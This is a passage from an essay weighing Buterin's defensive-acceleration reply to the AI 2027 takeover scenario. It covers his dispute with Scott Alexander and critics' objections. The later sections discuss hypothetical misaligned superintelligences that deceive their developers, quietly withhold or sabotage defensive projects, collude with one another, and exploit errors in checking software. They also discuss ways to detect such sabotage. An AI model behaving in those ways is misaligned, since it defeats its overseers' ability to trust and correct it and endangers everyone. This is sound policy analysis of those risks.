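- Consensus-1 cannot hack every country's or city's defenses and disable them at once.
- Consensus-1 does not control public information so completely that nobody wants to mount a defense.

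Buterin thinks local control is possible but not assured. Governments might lazily depend on one supplier, such as the data company Palantir, or they might choose open-source technology that local people develop.

Buterin is more optimistic than most experts about defending against hacking. An attacker who alone had a superhuman bug finder would at first find many flaws to exploit. Once everyone has such tools, developers can find and fix bugs before releasing their code, and later attackers will find few left. Buterin expects bugs to survive where people struggle to define what they want a program to do, and in software where security matters less. He thinks neither exception applies to the systems that keep people alive. Those systems would also need hardware that people can check for tampering.

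Much of this is a prediction about future software. Buterin's graph of falling bug rates is weak support, since the figures come from a survey by an AI research tool. Hospitals and power stations can run old programs for decades, so flaws may go unrepaired even after they are found. His better argument is about the consistency of AI 2027, which describes 100 million superintelligent copies that think 2,400 times faster than people. If they could not write secure code, he says, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the scenario assumes.

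Buterin wants a more fragmented internet to protect people against persuasion, along with AI assistants that run on their own devices and serve their interests. An early example is a Taiwanese app that scans messages for scams and rumors. He concedes that getting everyone to use such tools quickly would be very hard. But it may be enough for politicians, civil servants and programmers to have them if the important decisions fall within a single election cycle.

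### Open models, China and treaties

Buterin bases his policy conclusions on his claim that people can influence how far the leading AI gets ahead. Some opponents of open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, think defense is hopeless and want well-meaning developers to reach superintelligence first. Buterin replies that defense is hopeless precisely when one developer gets far ahead of everybody else. He therefore wants AI to spread widely enough to keep a balance of power, but he does not think openness justifies speeding up development of the most advanced AI.

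Buterin thinks it is dangerous for American companies to race China. If the winner's AI were misaligned, pursuing goals its developers did not intend, nobody would be able to resist it. The risk would grow if the winner worked closely with the military. He says defenders should focus more on protecting potential victims ("armor the sheep") and less on hunting attackers, because an AI could take over a universal surveillance system and use it to attack.

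Buterin still wanted to slow down superintelligence, which he thought would be safer if it arrived in ten years rather than three, and safer still in thirty. He considered a treaty on the most advanced hardware the least intrusive and most robust way to slow it. Much of the technology for securing hardware would also help inspectors verify compliance. Militaries would press for exemptions, but he insisted that governments refuse them, since progress by militaries alone might be worse than no treaty.

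This is a change from 2023, when Buterin doubted that a balance among many AIs could last. His defense now depends on the second-strongest AI staying close to the strongest, and he gives no new reason to expect the gap to stay small by itself. A treaty that slowed the leaders would help keep it small. So would open-weight models, but they also reach people who want to make a plague, and nobody can recall a model after its release. Spreading AI therefore makes people safer only if the filters, sensors and secure computers arrive at about the same time.

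### The dispute with Scott Alexander

*Against SURA*, published on October 31, 2026, sets out what Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, would do if governments failed to stop the AI race. His first choice, Plan A, is a global pause that he hopes would last decades. In his fallback, Plan C, the companies that take misalignment seriously would build up a lead and then agree to pause among themselves. They would use that lead to do safety research with AI on the brink of superintelligence, and release their AI just before less careful rivals caught up. A six-month lead would allow six months of research. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if the race continues.

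Alexander uses SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") for the view that careful companies must stop even if others carry on, and that their employees should quit and warn the public. He objects that its supporters have no plan for a race that continues without them.

Buterin (2026) replied on November 28 in *Contra Scott on SURA*, saying he had only medium confidence in his views. He calls Alexander one of his heroes and accepts that Plan C looks sensible to those who would carry it out. But he thinks it is effectively the same as the cruder American nationalism of some technology entrepreneurs. Both groups believe powerful AI is dangerous and see themselves as the good guys, so they conclude that they should build it first.

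Buterin argues that Plan C abandons an ideal from one of Alexander's own essays from the 2010s. Alexander called honest debate an asymmetric weapon, because it works better for people who are right, and violence a symmetric one, because it works equally well for anybody. Buterin suspects that in most conflicts the other side has equally good reasons to think it is right, so people who show their opponents no mercy may ruin the world. The distinction also explains much of d/acc. An air filter protects people without giving its owner power over them, but a lead in superintelligence gives power to whoever holds it.

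According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin also warns that Plan C could defeat itself. If several companies adopted it, each might see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat, and the careful companies would end up racing one another. This is a serious problem for Alexander because the plan needs those companies to trust each other when a lead is most valuable.

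EconoTimes reports that Buterin wants defensive AI tools spread so widely that no organization has a decisive advantage. He also suggests a "transparent sandbox" that would divide a model's parameters among several legal jurisdictions, so that no one organization controlled all of them. The sandbox may not be his first choice, since it would suit someone with the views he considers in the last part of his essay, where he describes what he would do if he were more convinced that superintelligence was near and more opposed to open-weight models. He is sympathetic to open-weight developers in China and elsewhere. A second EconoTimes report, *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), adds cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight to his proposals.

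Computer security remains central to his plans. In an October speech in Singapore, covered in FintecDaily's *Vitalik新加坡演讲* (2026), he said that AI's growing ability to find software flaws makes higher security standards both possible and necessary. He expects the problem to reach hardware eventually. His phrase for this is "not your silicon, not your keys", adapted from the cryptocurrency saying "not your keys, not your coins", which means that only people who hold their own passwords really own their money.

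Buterin very probably still favors slowing AI down. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, he calls alarm at companies going "full speed ahead" natural for anyone who thinks superintelligence could soon destroy the world, and he says plans to accelerate make him very uncomfortable. Earlier in November, Francis (2026) reported in *Crypto Bubble Check* that Buterin backs slowing the race to build AI data centers. It is less clear that he still wants the soft pause of January 2025, with its weekly signatures. Neither EconoTimes report mentions it.

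Buterin and Alexander are closer on pausing than the title of Buterin's essay suggests. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's reply that his first choice is still a mutual pause that includes governments. Alexander also accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause of their own. Zvi Mowshowitz sharply criticizes Alexander in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), but also thinks the practical differences are smaller than they first appear. Buterin and Alexander mainly disagree about what to do if governments refuse to pause. Alexander would want the most careful companies to be as far ahead as possible, while Buterin would try to make everyone else harder to attack.

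## Where do critics say the offense-defense argument fails?

Buterin's plan to make everyone harder to attack depends on people knowing which technologies will do that and installing them in time. Critics doubt that people can do either. They also doubt that defenses designed for a virus would hold against a superintelligence, and some think people must stop certain dangers at the source.

### Which side does a technology help?

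Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive. Asking whether a technology's owner can use it to kill people or to save them doesn't reliably separate offensive technologies from defensive ones. A government could kill people by withholding a vaccine, for example, but nobody would call the vaccine a weapon. Nielsen finds it clearer to ask whose interests a technology serves, though people who spread misinformation often sincerely believe they are helping.

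In his 2023 essay, Buterin concedes that any classification of technologies as offensive or defensive will be imperfect, and he compares defense to freedom. People find the idea of freedom useful even though they disagree over whether high taxes reduce it or increase it by sparing people from hardship. This answer is good enough for a donor, who can fund air filters and avoid technologies that are hard to classify. It helps less with AI, because the same model can find a software flaw for someone who wants to fix it and for someone who wants to exploit it.

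Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance can also change with how much each side spends. For a given kind of attack, they divide the defender's spending by the least an attacker must spend to reach a chosen level of success. A higher ratio means an easier attack. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome a $1 million defense, the ratio is one-third. Some earlier definitions assumed a fixed ratio, so that $6 million would always overcome a $2 million defense, but Garfinkel and Dafoe let the ratio vary with spending.

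Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a border wall. A wall that covers half the border achieves little because the attacker can go around it, so a defender who doubles the budget and closes the gap gets much more than twice the protection. France stopped its Maginot Line short of the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany invaded through Belgium. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defense would plausibly have done better if both countries had spent twice as much. In their models of ground invasions and of attacks through undiscovered software flaws, increased spending by both sides helps the attacker at first, but further increases help the defender.

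A simple calculation shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same independent chance, p, of finding each one. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which average 100 × p × (1 − p). That is nine flaws if both sides find 10%, 25 if both find half, and nine again if both find 90%.

Clean air also has to reach a threshold of coverage before it can stop an outbreak. In the earlier calculation for a disease with an R0 of 15, three measures that each covered half of transmission left every case infecting 5.2 others. At that rate, about 99% of a population without immunity would eventually catch the disease, according to the standard formula for the final size of an epidemic. At 90% coverage about half would catch it, and at full coverage the outbreak would die out. The first filters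 a society installs would therefore mostly delay infections, which helps a great deal if a vaccine is on the way but much less otherwise.

A partial shift toward defense could even do harm in military competition. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* describes a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily to deter attacks and any war is large. When offense has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. A policy that reduced offense's advantage from large to moderate could therefore leave both states worse off. This problem doesn't arise with natural diseases, because defenses such as air filters don't prompt anyone to build more weapons.

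Buterin told 80,000 Hours that offense can have the advantage in one domain without disaster, because defense in other domains can compensate. Cannons defeated castles, for example, but he thinks it is unclear whether warfare as a whole favors attackers more than it did 1,000 years ago. Compensation works only if the attack has to pass through the domain with the strong defense. Secure computers would obstruct an AI that needed to hack a laboratory to make a virus, but not a scientist who already worked in one. Nuclear weapons are also a problem for Buterin's argument, since the nuclear powers have relied mainly on the threat of retaliation rather than on strong defenses in any domain.

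### Will anyone build the defenses in time?

Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay on AI 2027 to the forum LessWrong, as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, with his own comments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, replied that he had not read the essay. He asked those who expect defensive AI to stay ahead where the AI was that could help people who had become psychotic after talking to chatbots by talking them out of it, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even after Covid, governments had not shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invested heavily in defenses.

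Two examples don't establish a rule, but indoor air fits the pattern, since few of the English care homes in the filter trial already had filters. Buterin answers that AI would also speed up installing defenses. Kokotajlo challenged him to write his own version of AI 2027 showing who would build the defenses and when. He predicted that Buterin would run into trouble with the AI assistants meant to help people resist persuasion, because it might not be possible to build them until 2028. By then, he thought, the leading company's misaligned AI might already be undermining the people who tried.

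Nielsen is more concerned with incentives. He thinks markets generally undersupply safety, including shared benefits such as clean air. He says the companies that made Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times the profit. Buterin also distrusts the profit motive here, but his 2023 essay doesn't explain how to change market incentives in the way a carbon price does for pollution. Buterin hoped d/acc would appeal to developers because it gives them something profitable to build, whereas the AI safety movement mostly tells them to stop. Nielsen doubts an appeal to values is enough. Admiration for protective inventions can also fade, while a subsidy or a legal duty influences even people who have never heard of d/acc.

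Buterin's later proposal to make companies liable when an AI hijacks their equipment would create one such duty. In his 2025 essay, Buterin also argues that technologies that help people survive often improve ordinary life. Solar panels and batteries supply cheap clean power and keep a village running when the grid fails, so customers pay for some of the defense without meaning to. Investors have also shown some interest. In 2024 the startup incubator Entrepreneur First launched a defensive acceleration program that paid founders stipends in return for an option to invest $250,000. But commercial demand is much weaker for goods such as mask stockpiles, which few people want until a pandemic begins.

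Computer security is the best current test of whether defenders can keep up, because AI is already helping both attackers and defenders. Under Project Glasswing, the AI company Anthropic gives selected organizations a powerful model to help them secure their software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%.

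Slow repairs can cancel the advantage that defenders gain from better tools. Suppose the defender in the example of the 100 flaws repairs only a fraction, f, of the flaws it finds. The attacker can then use 100 × p × (1 − f × p) of them. If f is one-half or less, this number keeps growing as both sides get better at finding flaws, and the advantage never shifts to the defender. The 4% reflects only one point in time, though, and maintainers may fix many of the remaining flaws before anybody exploits them.

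Buterin would rather eliminate the flaws before release, using formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program does what its designers specified. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*, he wrote in May 2026 that AI-assisted verification is a major reason he rejects the claim that AI bug-finders will make secure code impossible. He would verify a program's most important parts and isolate the rest so that a fault there does less damage. This is a sensible answer to the repair problem, at least for new software. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* is also optimistic but more conditional. It argues that AI is getting better at both finding and patching flaws, and that whether attackers or defenders benefit depends on how the technology develops.

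Buterin later warned, in October, that AI could weaken the cryptography behind private messages and digital money, as Ishtiaque (2026) reports in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*. Verification alone cannot remove this danger, because a proof that a program carries out an encryption method correctly is little use if an AI can break the method itself.

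Smith and Naam (2026), in *AI biosecurity*, argue that scientists don't understand the human body well enough, and can't change it easily enough, to make it nearly invulnerable, as code might become. They also think experts underestimate how fast AI improves. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test in 2030, but AI had already done so by April 2025.

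Kaelber (2026), who works on AI-assisted bioengineering and studies how viruses jump between species, takes a middle position in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. He says current tools can help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but cannot design one from scratch or replace the supplies needed to make it. He cites the success rate for designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, which rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about half in 2025, and therefore expects small teams to be able to do work that once needed large ones. He concludes that the main defense against AI-designed viruses is the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses, which supports much of Buterin's program.

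A laboratory trial gives some reassurance about beginners. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped 153 novices complete a core set of biology tasks, and found no significant difference. This is compatible with AI's high score on the virology test, since good advice doesn't give a beginner laboratory skill. But the trial provides little evidence about trained biologists using the models of late 2026, who are closer to the people Kaelber worries about.

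Smith and Naam also argue that the relevant standard is what AI will be able to do by the time society has a strong biological defense, not what today's models can do. Building that defense could take a long time, since the far-UVC trial in Nova Scotia's care homes alone compares infections over three years.

### An opponent that can plan

Unlike a natural virus, an intelligent attacker would search for the one building without a filter. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raised this problem under Kokotajlo's post. Buterin's essay argues that biological weapons, hacking and persuasion could each fail. Demski replied that a misaligned superintelligence would probably find a better method than any people can think of, so showing that particular methods could fail proves little.

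This objection is hard to answer because it does not depend on any particular attack. For the same reason, it applies to every plan for living alongside a misaligned superintelligence, not only Buterin's. His best reply is his deterrence argument, since unfamiliar defenses might also make the AI less sure of success. Kokotajlo partly accepts this. He suspects real events would be messier than the quick biological attack in AI 2027, which he and his co-authors kept simple and short. He still expects humanity to lose if the first superintelligence is deceiving the company that built it and the US government, and both trust it.

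Demski also pointed out that AI would be developing the defenses. If the best AIs were working together against humans, they could fail to produce a crucial technology or produce a poor version of it. Buterin thinks a world that had cured cancer and aging would probably have a wearable device that makes and injects protection against any new infection. Kokotajlo agrees, as long as an aligned superintelligence is competing with the misaligned ones. Otherwise, he expects the leading companies to absorb or crush their rivals, leaving the device controlled by AIs with a reason to sabotage it.

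Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might advance, replied that an AI that withheld work would run some risk of being caught. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for 50. If the experts proposed an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the company would have some evidence of sabotage and could train the AI not to hold back. Davidson doubted that the company in AI 2027 would make this much effort and was unsure how much it would help.

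Kokotajlo thought people who suspected the AI would struggle to convince anyone else. He compared the AI's position to OpenAI's. A company that wanted to prevent a concentration of power, he argued, would develop better rules for governing itself and lobby to make them compulsory. OpenAI doesn't do this, but people disagree about whether that shows bad intent. A misaligned AI could likewise fund many impressive defensive projects and leave out the few that would stop it.

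Lukas Finnveden, another participant, objected that a company has much more power over its AI than a few critics have over OpenAI. He thought a company united behind d/acc would change its AI's behavior, much as pressure from the government and most of civil society would change OpenAI's. Kokotajlo called this fair, but he had imagined leaders who trusted the AI and only a few junior employees who didn't.

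Davidson's test should work best for defenses that people already understand. Experts would notice if an AI left air filters off its list, and a technician can measure whether a filter removes particles. Experts would find it harder to notice a subtle flaw in a new vaccine, or the absence of an invention that nobody had thought of. This is a good reason for Buterin to insist on open designs that outsiders can check. But Thane Ruthenis warned that if a superintelligence offered tools to prove its good faith, even mathematically checkable ones might exploit errors in the checking software.

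Buterin relies on other AIs to help, but critics question whose side they would take. Demski thinks even hundreds of companies might not be enough, because they would train their AIs on similar data with similar methods. Finnveden expects that several misaligned superintelligences could cooperate to overthrow humanity and share the gains. Davidson replied that a single defector could expose the others, and that humans could offer it a reward backed by legal institutions, while the plotters could offer only promises to each other. Finnveden supports trying such deals but doubts that people would credibly offer an AI a large enough share of future resources.

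Even defenses that work might not stop an AI takeover. Kokotajlo grants that Buterin's measures could prevent a sudden, total victory for Consensus-1, the AI that takes over in AI 2027. But he argues that even if a country like France had a power grid that could survive hacking, it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies.

### Stopping threats at the source

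Kokotajlo thought he might disagree with only one policy conclusion in Buterin's essay, the preference for protecting potential victims over hunting attackers. He would choose protection too if it were always possible, but societies deal with murder by catching murderers because it isn't feasible to give everybody enough body armor to make murder impossible. He wants to decide case by case, and he thinks superintelligence is like murder in this respect. In his view, the world may be able to tolerate misalignment in weaker AIs, but the most powerful AIs at any given time must be aligned.

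The comparison with murder works better for AI than for pandemics. Police investigate most murders after they happen, and the threat of punishment deters some others. An engineered pandemic might kill millions before anyone identified its maker, so stopping pandemics at the source would require catching every maker beforehand. If one were missed, air filters and vaccines would limit the damage. With a superintelligence that could defeat every defense, a single failure of prevention might be irreversible, so prevention matters more and protection is less useful.

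Nielsen thinks some knowledge might be too dangerous for any defense. His "recipes for ruin" are technologies that could threaten civilization and would be easy to make once people knew how. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. If they do, he calls it a good start but thinks the only workable policy may be to avoid discovering them. Nobody knows whether they exist, and searching for proof could uncover one. Smith and Naam reach a similar conclusion about biology without assuming the weapons would be easy to make. Because human bodies will remain vulnerable, they want stronger physical defenses and as much effort as possible to prevent anyone from creating the worst weapons.

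Buterin's main reply, which he gave to 80,000 Hours, is that many groups would try to seize the power needed to stop superintelligence and use it for their own purposes. That power would have to be great, he said, because an AI one step short of the dangerous kind could earn its maker trillions of dollars. Groups that seized it might ban other technologies, such as genetic engineering to raise human intelligence, which Buterin wants to accelerate.

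This is a strong argument against universal surveillance, but some controls at the source are much narrower. Kaelber says that even with AI's help, people need vital parts of the biology supply chain to make viruses, so governments could watch a limited set of suppliers rather than the whole population. Buterin's own soft pause and hardware treaty also act at the source, so his practical dispute with Kokotajlo is mostly about how much to rely on prevention and who should control it.

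Like Buterin, Kokotajlo doesn't want a single all-powerful AI or government, and he worries about making one AI dominant and trusting it to stay aligned. He also agrees that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if defense can work. He favors international regulation of advanced AI by a body that would be a single authority only in the limited sense that the UN Security Council is. He thinks this could work even if attackers generally have the advantage. Noah Weinberger, who studies political science, answered that the Security Council is a discouraging model because the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

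Kokotajlo also concedes that defense would have a better chance if AI advanced more slowly, because people would have more time to develop and install it. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader even while AI was rapidly improving itself. But at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects alignment work to set a careful company back by more than three months.

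He fears that defenders six months behind would lose, because the leading AI could think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their preparations. Davidson considers a six-month lag tolerable, since an AI takeover might take years, as might building physical defenses.
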